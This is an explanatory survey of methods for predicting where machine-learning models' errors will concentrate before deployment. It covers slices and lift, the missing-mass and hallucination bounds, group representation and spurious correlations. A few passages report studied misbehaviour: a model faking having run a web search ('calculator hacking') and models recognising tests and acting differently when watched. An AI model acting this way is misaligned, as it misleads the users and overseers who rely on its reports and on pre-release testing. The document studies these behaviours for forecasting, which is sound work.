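# Predicting where a model's errors will concentrate before it is deployed

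## What it means to say where a model's errors will fall

Machine-learning models make more mistakes on some kinds of input than on others. An image classifier with a high overall score may still miss most examples of one kind of object, and a chatbot that handles most requests well may give bad answers in one language or misleading answers on one kind of task. Predicting where a model's errors will concentrate means identifying these weak spots, and if possible quantifying them, before the model is deployed. An average score does not show where they are. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, the guide to a tool for finding weak groups, warns that developers who rely on a single aggregate score can overlook groups of inputs on which a model fails far more often.

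Training data are the examples from which a learning algorithm sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Held-out data are examples that the developer keeps out of training, so that the model's score on them indicates how it will do on new inputs of the same sort. A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on chosen examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Deployment is the model's release into real use, where users choose the inputs.

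Pretraining and post-training both matter to a forecaster. Gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a forecaster who studies only the pretraining text misses much of what shaped the finished model.

### Dimensions, slices and lift

A dimension is any property by which one can sort inputs or behaviours, such as topic, format, user group, required skill or type of misconduct. A slice is a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which one can measure the error rate separately. For example, *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a car detector that performs poorly on vintage vehicles.

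A slice of tabular data can be defined exactly. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) defines it as the rows that meet one or more conditions joined by "and", with at most one condition per column, such as women who hold a PhD. Photographs and free text have no such columns, so deciding what belongs in a slice takes some judgement. *Domino* (2022) describes slices as coherent subgroups, possibly overlapping, that an expert in the field would recognise. A set of errors is no use for prediction unless the errors share a property. As *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out, a random selection of misclassified images has a high error rate but is unlikely to be coherent, so nobody could tell whether the next image belongs with them.

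Lift is the error rate in a slice divided by the overall error rate. A lift of 1 means that the slice is no worse than average. To connect it with the overall rate, divide all inputs into slices that do not overlap and leave nothing out. If slice *s* holds a share *p* of the inputs and has an error rate *e*, the overall error rate *E* is

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

Each term is one slice's contribution to the total. Dividing a term by *E* gives the slice's share of all errors, which Microsoft's tool reports as "error coverage". This share equals the slice's share of inputs times its lift. Sagadeeva and Boehm use the same identity in their scoring formula, where lift appears both as a ratio of error rates and as the share of errors divided by the share of rows.

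Suppose that 400 of 10,000 requests fail, and that one slice of 1,000 requests contains 240 of the failures.

| | Requests | Failures | Error rate | Share of failures | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | 1,000 | 240 | 24% | 60% | 6 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 160 | 1.8% | 40% | 0.44 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 100% | 1 |

One slice makes up a tenth of the traffic and contains 60% of the errors. The model still handles 76% of the requests in that slice correctly, so a reviewer who read all of them would spend most of the time on good answers. High lift is a reason to look at a slice first, but it does not mean that the model is usually wrong there.

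The formula also shows how the overall error rate can change while the model stays the same. If the slice grows from 10% to 30% of traffic and both error rates stay fixed, the overall rate rises from 4% to about 8.4%. The slice's lift falls from 6 to 2.8, only because the overall rate is now closer to the slice's own error rate. A forecast therefore needs both the error rates and the mix of inputs, which often come from different evidence.

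Lift is unreliable for small slices. In this example, two failures among five requests would give a lift of 10 but would be almost no evidence of a real weak spot. By default, *SliceLine* ignores any slice smaller than 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. This protects against flukes but also hides weak spots that are real but rare.

### Ranking, rate and the unlisted failure

People who ask where a model will fail may want to know which slices of the data will be worst, how often the model will fail in each slice, or whether it will fail in a way nobody has listed. A manager assigning ten reviewers can work from a ranking of the slices alone, but deciding whether to release the model usually requires the failure rates.

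A forecast can correctly rank which errors will be most common and still be far off on how often a particular one occurs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often several of OpenAI's models would misbehave by having each continue conversations that users had held with an earlier model. Across 60 pairings of a misbehaviour with a release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the common misbehaviours were mostly the ones they expected. But for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2.

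Williams and colleagues judge their forecasts on whether the list of misbehaviours was complete, whether each misbehaviour rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones. Predicting whether a misbehaviour will rise or fall is a little different from ranking slices, since a slice can improve from one model to the next and still be the worst.

Unlisted failures need a separate measure because nobody can compute an error rate for a category that has not been identified yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen so far. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to an unrecorded species. Every failure is new at first, so this probability starts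 at the overall failure rate, and it can only fall as testers find more kinds of failure.

On a set of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, the probability that the next session would show a new type of failure started at around 0.15 and fell slowly to below 0.1. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average before it could certify a value under 0.1. At 0.1, roughly two of every three failing sessions would still show a type of failure that the testers had not seen. This probability depends heavily on how finely one sorts the failures. Li and colleagues had a language model describe the failures in roughly 750 failing sessions and grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. With broader categories, the probability would fall faster. It also doesn't account for harm, as they acknowledge, so a rare and disastrous failure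 counts for no more than a trivial one of the same frequency. Nor does it indicate what the new failure will be.

### Errors of capability and errors of behaviour

Some errors happen because the model cannot do the task, and others happen because it can but does something else. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (successfully showing it).

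*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" to mean a model's systematic tendencies. In one of its examples, a system that assigns staff to tasks finds the best allocations when it isn't given gender or age, but produces poor ones when it is, because those details bias it. This suggests testing for such errors by removing the detail that should not matter and running the task again. Errors caused by the bias should disappear, while those caused by a lack of capability should remain.

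The two kinds also differ in that more of a capability helps, or at least does no harm, while too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. For example, a model might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model picks the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a range of acceptable tendency, with success likely inside the range and unlikely outside it. In their experiments on six families of language models, estimates of capability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone. The evidence is narrow so far, because they measured only four tendencies, including a preference for red over blue, and used easy questions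 so that lack of ability would not affect the results. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the approach to more traits.

Ranking slices by difficulty will find many capability errors but can miss behavioural errors entirely, because a model may make a biased allocation or fake a search even on easy work. Many errors involve both capability and behaviour. When a model invents an answer to an obscure question, the missing fact is a gap in capability, and answering anyway is behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call this behaviour ultracrepidarianism and include it among their four tendencies. Either more knowledge or a greater readiness to admit ignorance would remove the error.

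### What a forecaster has to go on, and when

Before training, only the data can be examined. They can show which topics, languages or groups the examples cover thinly, and which spurious features a model might pick up (properties that accompany the right answer without being the reason for it). But they can't settle what the model will learn, because training data fix behaviour only on the inputs they contain, and infinitely many functions agree on those inputs while differing elsewhere, as *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out. The problem remains in post-training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that fine-tuning and preference training also work by changing the data a model learns from, and so shape its inner workings only indirectly.

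Once the model exists, developers can run it on held-out examples and count the errors in each slice. They need held-out examples because a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes, and so makes few errors there. With held-out tests, developers can rank slices and estimate error rates for any property that someone can label. The estimates are imprecise for rare slices, since a slice that makes up 0.1% of a 10,000-example test set has only ten examples. The tests also cannot measure errors on kinds of input that the test set does not contain.

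A model's score on held-out data doesn't show where its errors will fall, which can cause problems when the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that in computer vision, language processing, medical imaging and genomics, a training procedure can produce models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently once conditions change. In one experiment, described in Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, the researchers trained several models to detect eye disease, varying only the random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training). They then tested the models on photographs from a type of camera that the training images did not include. To design this test, someone first had to identify camera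 type as a condition that might affect the models' performance.

Behavioural errors pose a further difficulty because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own sessions came from tests or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

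If an earlier model has been in use, its records show the actual mix of requests, which a test set usually lacks. Before release, developers can have the new model answer those requests and estimate both the rates and the shares in the formula. This method has three limits. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations contain no requests for tools that the old model did not have. Traffic also changes with the seasons, with events and as people discover what a better model can do. These limits are greatest for agents, which take many steps in outside systems with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers agents' behaviour in operation difficult to predict from pre-release testing alone.

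### Why prediction is harder than explanation

AISI's agenda discusses language models' failures on inputs unlike their training data. One example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B cannot say what B is. AISI calls most current explanations of such failures "post-hoc stories", for example that the model relied on a brittle shortcut, and says that no theory behind them could have predicted the failure in advance.

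Explaining a model's errors after they occur is easier than predicting them, partly because the person explaining already knows which of the many possible solutions training arrived at, while a forecaster has to allow for all of them. "It learned a shortcut" fits almost any failure, but before the failure it would also have fitted many shortcuts that the model never took.

Choosing the slice afterwards also makes the explanation look better supported than it is. If we sort the requests of the model with a 4% error rate by a thousand properties unrelated to its mistakes, each marking 50 requests, about 14 of those slices will contain six or more failures by luck alone, which is a lift of at least 3. Each would look like a discovery, and a plausible reason would be easy to find. This happens with real data too. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), which credits the observation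 to Johnson and colleagues, models that do badly on an automatically found slice often do not do badly on the full set of examples of the concept that seems to describe it. A search through held-out errors therefore produces hypotheses, which need to be tested on fresh examples before anyone relies on them.

AISI's complaint applies with less force where next month's requests resemble last month's. There, a forecaster can count failures in each slice, assume the rates will hold, and do reasonably well without any theory of why the model fails. With a new camera or a new tool, the forecaster can no longer make that assumption, and past counts give little guidance.

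## Estimating errors from what the training data covers thinly

A forecaster can count what is in the training data before the model exists. The simplest prediction is that the model will do worst on whatever appears least often in that data, such as minor public figures, rare diseases or patient groups shown in few of the training images. For one class of facts, the count also gives a minimum error rate. Counts predict errors much better for things a model has to memorise than for tasks that follow a rule.

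### How much a sample leaves out

Any body of training text is a sample, so it lacks some of what users will ask about. The missing mass is the probability that the next item from the same source is not in the sample. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of items that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample.

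This works because an example removed from the sample would be new to the rest only if it was a singleton, an item that occurred once. The share of singletons is therefore the share of examples that would be new to the rest, and the next example should be new about equally often.

Suppose a corpus contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is those 200,000 statements divided by the full million, or 20%, which suggests that about one in five further statements would concern a person whose birthday the corpus lacks. The rate would still be 20% if the other 800,000 statements were all about the same thousand celebrities, even though nearly everyone in the corpus would then have their birthday stated only once.

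With a sample this large, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass. This follows from a guarantee that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier statistical work. The guarantee holds no matter how unevenly the source mentions different people.

### From missing facts to wrong answers

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connected the missing mass to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Its theorem covers a model that generates text without a prompt and never answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to questions, and to training data in which some of the answers are "I don't know".

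The extended theorem applies to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers independently of every other question, so nothing else in the data gives a clue. Birthdays come close to this. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each question comes up as often in use as it did in training. An "I don't know" counts neither as a singleton nor as an error. Under these assumptions, any learning method that receives *N* training examples will, with at least 99% probability, produce a model for which

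error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term accounts for random variation in the sample.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*m*, *δ* is the difference between how often the model produces one of them and how often one of them occurs in the source of the training data. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could predict its training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

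The proof first uses the model to classify answers as right or wrong. This classifier accepts any answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/*m*, and it is tested on an even mix of right answers and randomly chosen wrong ones. Apart from the correction terms, the model's error rate when it generates answers must be at least twice the classifier's. If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, the model produces that answer fairly often. If it rejects a right answer, the model rarely produces that answer, and a calibrated model must then spread the probability over other unlikely answers, nearly all of them wrong.

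Some questions have answers that never appeared in training. Training could not have depended on those answers, so we can treat them as if they were drawn at random afterward. The judge is then wrong on half of these questions on average, whatever the model has learned. These questions therefore add half the missing mass to the judge's error rate. Doubling that gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

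If 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, a base model (one that has had pretraining but no post-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum is lower for smaller samples because of the theorem's correction terms. With perfect calibration, it is 18% for 100 million statements and 7.7% for a million, and there is no guaranteed minimum for 100,000. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the singleton rate. Their example is a model that memorises every answer in the data and picks at random for the rest. With a million statements, its error rate would be at most about 21%.

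That model answers every singleton correctly. It makes errors only about people whose birthdays are absent from the data, and the singletons only indicate how often such people will come up. Someone who wants to list the likely errors should therefore start with facts the data never states.

The theorem is also useful for comparing kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala contrast posts about who ate what for lunch, perhaps half of which appear only once, with the titles of research articles, which appear in many places. A calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes, but there is no statistical reason for it to invent article titles. Models were notorious for inventing them, so Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors have another cause, such as too little capacity to store everything in the training data.

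### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation with data they fully controlled. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. Miao and Kearns varied how often the training records repeated. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

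This is only half the slope that the birthday example would suggest. The result is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. But a forecaster who used the singleton rate as the predicted error rate would have expected about twice as many errors as occurred.

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, all several years old, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Fewer singletons again went with fewer false statements. In one experiment, they kept the singleton rate at about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times each late in the smallest model's training, which reduced false statements by roughly 40%. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models worse, while early repetition reduced their false statements by 8–10%. Two developers with the same facts in their data could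 therefore get quite different error rates, depending on how they train.

### Frequency in larger corpora

Real models also make mistakes about facts they have seen several times, so researchers have looked at how accuracy changes with frequency. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that the frequency of an entity (a person, place or thing) in the training text predicts how accurately a model answers factual questions about it. In the same year, McCoy and colleagues made the broader claim that models do worse when the task or the right answer is improbable text, even if the task has a fixed procedure.

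Checking whether a model makes more errors on facts that are rare in its training data requires access to that data, which the leading developers do not publish. Recent studies of models with open data find that this relation still holds. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorted questions by how many documents in a public corpus, FineWeb-Edu, contained the answer, and tested nanochat models trained on that corpus. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separated the frequency of an entity from the frequency of the particular name used for it. In every model with open training data that the study examined, accuracy was higher when either frequency was higher. For the best-known names, the entity's frequency was the better predictor of accuracy.

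Model size also matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references and checked more than 8,900 of the results. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the log of the parameter count and the log of how much the training data covered the topic. The two explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within single families. On this curve, a larger model can recall rarer topics as well as a smaller model recalls more common ones, so the weak spots shift to rarer topics as models grow. The result also fits Kalai and Vempala's guess about article titles, since limited capacity should hurt the least repeated topics first.

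A forecaster could fit this curve to an earlier model from the same family and use it to rank topics for the next model. Predictions across families are much less accurate, with 40% of the variance unexplained.

### Abstention, search and reasoning

A model that lacks a fact does not have to give a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not apply to this system because it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

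Models often answer even when they don't know the answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of grading. If each wrong answer instead lost nine points, a model would benefit from answering only when it was more than 90% confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

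For a finished assistant, then, the singleton rate better predicts how often the model will lack a fact than how often it will state a falsehood. To estimate the rate of falsehoods, a forecaster also needs to know how often the model answers when it lacks the fact, which the pretraining data do not show. If the model in the birthday example abstained on three-quarters of the birthdays it had never seen, its error rate would be closer to 5% than 20%.

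Search weakens the link further, because the model can look up what it did not memorise. But when *NanoKnow* supplied a source text with the question, accuracy still generally rose with the answer's frequency in pretraining. *MemoReason* (2026) found no such pattern. It replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much worse a reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, then did on questions about them. If familiarity with the names were helping, performance should have dropped most on documents with common names. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03. Averaging the name counts over a document is crude, so the test could have missed a real effect, but the counts would not have helped a forecaster here.

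Reasoning helps with a different kind of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the answer is one. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A model that has a procedure for counting letters and can carry it out doesn't need to have seen the answer in training, so the number of similar questions in the training data is a poor guide to whether it will make this kind of error.

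### Groups with few examples

For classifiers, the usual worry is a group of people or objects that makes up little of the training set. A model can often learn about one group from examples of another, so the group's own count is not the only thing that matters. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula with both counts:

error in group *g* ≈ *a* · *n_g*^(−*p*) + *b* · *n*^(−*q*) + *c*

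*n_g* is the number of training examples from the group, and *n* is the total number from all groups. The first term shrinks only as the group's own data grow, while the second shrinks as data from any group are added. The constant *c* is the error that no amount of data removes. All the constants can differ between groups, and estimating them requires training the model repeatedly on subsets of different sizes.

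In one of their experiments, a classifier labeled photographs by whether the subject travels by air or by land. The groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The fit gave *a* = 3.61, *p* = 0.47 and *c* = 0.0011 for animals, and *a* = 2.56, *p* = 0.54 and *c* = 0.0014 for vehicles. For both, *b* was practically zero, so training pictures of one group did practically nothing to reduce errors on the other. The table applies these values to a training set with few animals, assuming that animals make up a tenth of the pictures the classifier is given after deployment.

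| Training images | Animal error | Vehicle error | Overall error | Lift for animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals, 9,000 vehicles | 14.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.4 |
| Add 1,000 animals | 10.2% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| Add 1,000 vehicles | 14.2% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.5 |

The extra animals reduce the overall error more than the extra vehicles do, even though nine out of ten pictures in use show vehicles, because the first thousand examples of a group reduce error far more than the tenth thousand. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if groups differ only in size, small groups make up a larger share of the training set with the lowest overall error than of the population. If *p* is one half and the other constants are equal across groups, a group that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the training examples.

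On photographs of skin lesions, by contrast, the total number of images mattered for patients under 55 but hardly at all for older ones. Data from elsewhere can even make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. One study had contributed 7,401 benign images out of a total of 16,965 and no malignant ones. When Rolf and colleagues left it out, the model became better at telling malignant from benign lesions in the remaining studies, and its score rose from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

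The fitted constants are also unstable. In a test on book reviews, Rolf and colleagues estimated them from a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews, then calculated how to split a larger training set between two genres to keep the worst-group error low. On average, the calculated split did better than an equal split or one that matched the population. But for a training set eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten random pilots. The formula is reasonable for estimating the effect of a modest amount of extra data, but risky for training sets much larger than those already tried.

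A more basic objection is that some groups do not need their own data at all. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of constant size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on them. Neither the group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the earlier model's performance on the group predicted which pattern would appear.

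The effect did correlate with how far apart the model's internal representations placed the two groups before fine-tuning. If the model already represents old and young patients' X-rays similarly, whatever it learns from one group carries over to the other. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this when fine-tuning changes only the network's last layer, and offer preliminary evidence that the separation helps cause the effect. A forecaster who finds a thinly covered group can measure this separation and worry less if it is small. The model can still fail on a well-covered group for other reasons, such as a spurious feature in that group's examples.

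### When the model can learn a rule

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. A model can get systematic facts right without having seen them, so the missing mass can't be used to estimate its errors on them. The model may still get them wrong, and its failures can be very regular.

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a calculation from the Collatz problem in number theory. The calculation starts with an odd number *n*. While the number is odd, the calculation multiplies it by three, adds one and halves the result. Once the number is even, the calculation halves it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and then the answer, 13. The number of times each of these two loops runs depends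 on the input. For 7, the first loop runs three times and the second once.

The 56 models each wrote numbers in a different base, from base 2 to base 57. Each was trained on about 300 million examples, with inputs of up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. The models learned one combination of loop lengths at a time, going from less than 1% accuracy on it to nearly 100%, rather than improving gradually across all inputs. In every base, they learned the combinations in the same order, starting with the shortest loops.

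Frequency in the training data doesn't fully explain these errors. The combination with one pass through each loop covers a quarter of all odd numbers, and each additional pass halves the share. All the models trained on numbers from the same distribution, so frequency can't explain why one reached 25% accuracy and another 99.7%. It also doesn't determine which inputs a given model can handle. Two passes followed by one is as common as one pass followed by two, at an eighth of the inputs each, yet the base-11 model had learned the first combination and failed on almost every example of the second.

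Charton and Narayanan also tried two ways of increasing the share of training inputs with a long first loop, which is what a forecaster who blamed thin coverage would recommend. Accuracy fell to around zero in odd bases, while the results in even bases were mixed and overall no better than before.

The wrong answers were regular too. In about 90% of failures, the model did the arithmetic properly but ran a loop the wrong number of times, usually because it stopped at the longest length it had learned. Two patterns account for most of this:

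- If the model could handle the first loop but the second was too long, it halved too few times, and its answer was the right one multiplied by a power of two. In even bases the answer was usually slightly off this value, because those models had learned that the last digit must be odd.
- If the first loop was too long, the model used the longest first loop it knew and then halved once.

For example, 21 becomes 32 after one pass through the first loop and then needs five halvings to reach 1. The base-27 model had learned at most three halvings for inputs of this kind, so under the first pattern it would output 4.

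Regularities like these would have helped a forecaster. The base-15 and base-17 models both scored about 81%, and on the same 100,000 test inputs they were both right or both wrong in 98% of cases. Someone who had studied the first model's errors and knew roughly how far the second model's training would get could have predicted nearly all of the second model's errors. But they would have had to sort the inputs by loop length, which they couldn't see in a list of numbers unless they already knew how the calculation works.

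## Finding misleading correlations in the training data

A model can fail on an input that combines common properties in a way that is rare in the training data. If nearly every training picture of a gull shows the sea, a classifier may learn to recognise the sea and then misclassify a gull in a car park. The sea is then a spurious feature. A forecaster can look for such features by counting how often each property of the training inputs occurs with each answer.

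Training reduces a model's average error on the training examples, so the model can learn to use any property that helps with this. In a model that classifies birds, the water behind a gull can help reduce the error, just as the gull's beak can. Relying on the water adds little to the training error, because it gives the wrong answer for only a few pictures, and a large network can memorise those. After deployment, the model does well wherever waterbirds and water still occur together, and its errors concentrate on pictures that show one without the other.

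### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset to study misleading correlations by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. A classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water for waterbirds and forest for landbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the number of pictures for each combination of bird type and background.

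| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The training set has 1,113 pictures of waterbirds and 3,554 pictures with land backgrounds, so neither looks rare on its own. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training pictures and wrong on every picture in the two small groups.

We can also predict from the counts which small group should have the higher error rate. Of the pictures with a land background, 98.4% show landbirds, while 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. Land is therefore more strongly associated with landbirds than water is with waterbirds, so the error rate should be highest for waterbirds on land. Class sizes add to the problem, because landbirds make up 77% of the training set and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that this majority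 became a separate shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On held-out pictures, its average error was 2.7%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. Its worst-group error was 40%, a lift of about 15 over the average.

A further experiment with a training method meant to protect small groups points to the same weak spot. Accuracy on the smallest group, waterbirds on land, was 15.4 points lower on held-out pictures than on training pictures, compared with a drop of 1.0 point for the largest group.

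Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network on the same pictures in three ways and got very different worst-group errors, so the counts do not show how high that error will be.

| How they trained the network | Average accuracy | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Until it fitted the training data perfectly | 97.3% | 40.0% |
| With a strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 78.7% |
| For a single pass through the data | 93.8% | 93.3% |

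The last network scored about as well as one that used the background alone. Average accuracy alone would have shown a difference of 3.5 points between the best and worst of these models.

Even a group with many training examples can have a high error rate. In CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity photographs, few blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark, and it had an average accuracy of 94.8% but an error rate of 58.9% on its worst group. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 training pictures, about 25 times as many as the waterbirds on land. Each of these two groups made up around 1% of its training data.

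Newer models still have trouble with Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 model that handles images and text, without training it on the dataset. Although they told it to ignore the background, it misclassified 29.4% of the worst group, compared with 13.5% overall. Correlations in its pretraining data may explain these errors, but the unnatural look of the pasted pictures could also contribute.

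### Which correlation the model will use

A large dataset contains far more correlations than a model will rely on. To narrow them down, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Counting how often a feature appears with each label measures its predictivity but not its availability.

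Hermann and colleagues first tested the distinction on artificial data with two numerical features. The sign of the "core" feature matched the right answer 90% of the time. They made the other feature, the shortcut, more available by multiplying it by a larger number. When both features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but its scale was 64 times that of the core feature, networks still relied on it more than the statistically best classifier does, which also makes some use of it. This excess reliance was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

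For an idealised network with one hidden layer, they derived a simple rule. The network relies more on whichever feature has the larger value of

*a* × *μ*

where *a* is the feature's scale and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity. By their conversion, *μ* is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.52 for one that is right 70% of the time. The weaker feature would therefore win once its scale was about 2.4 times larger. The derivation uses several approximations, so this threshold will not carry over to real networks. It does show that a forecaster who ranks correlations by predictivity alone can pick the wrong one.

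In images, larger features are more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and it relied more on the larger shape's colour even when that colour was less predictive. They also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the correct label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures whose bird and background didn't match fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and making the background grey each reduced the problem.

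A forecaster could test availability before training. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Hermann and Lampinen that, of two equally predictive features, a network usually favours the one that a linear classifier can decode more easily from the untrained network. But according to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a measure of availability can miss a second shortcut that the model learns later than the first. The measure also rises with predictivity, so availability and predictivity are hard to separate in practice.

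### Correlations in post-training data

In a language model's post-training data, behaviours such as writing code, refusing or contradicting the user take the place of labels like "waterbird". Developers usually assemble these data from many separate sets, each meant to train one behaviour. The examples in a set show when the behaviour is right but rarely when it is wrong, so the model may treat some incidental property of the set as the signal for it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names the problem after these chunks of data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) also traces such correlations to how people assemble datasets, though its examples are side effects outside the training domain.

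The failures can be odd. When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was wrong and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle.

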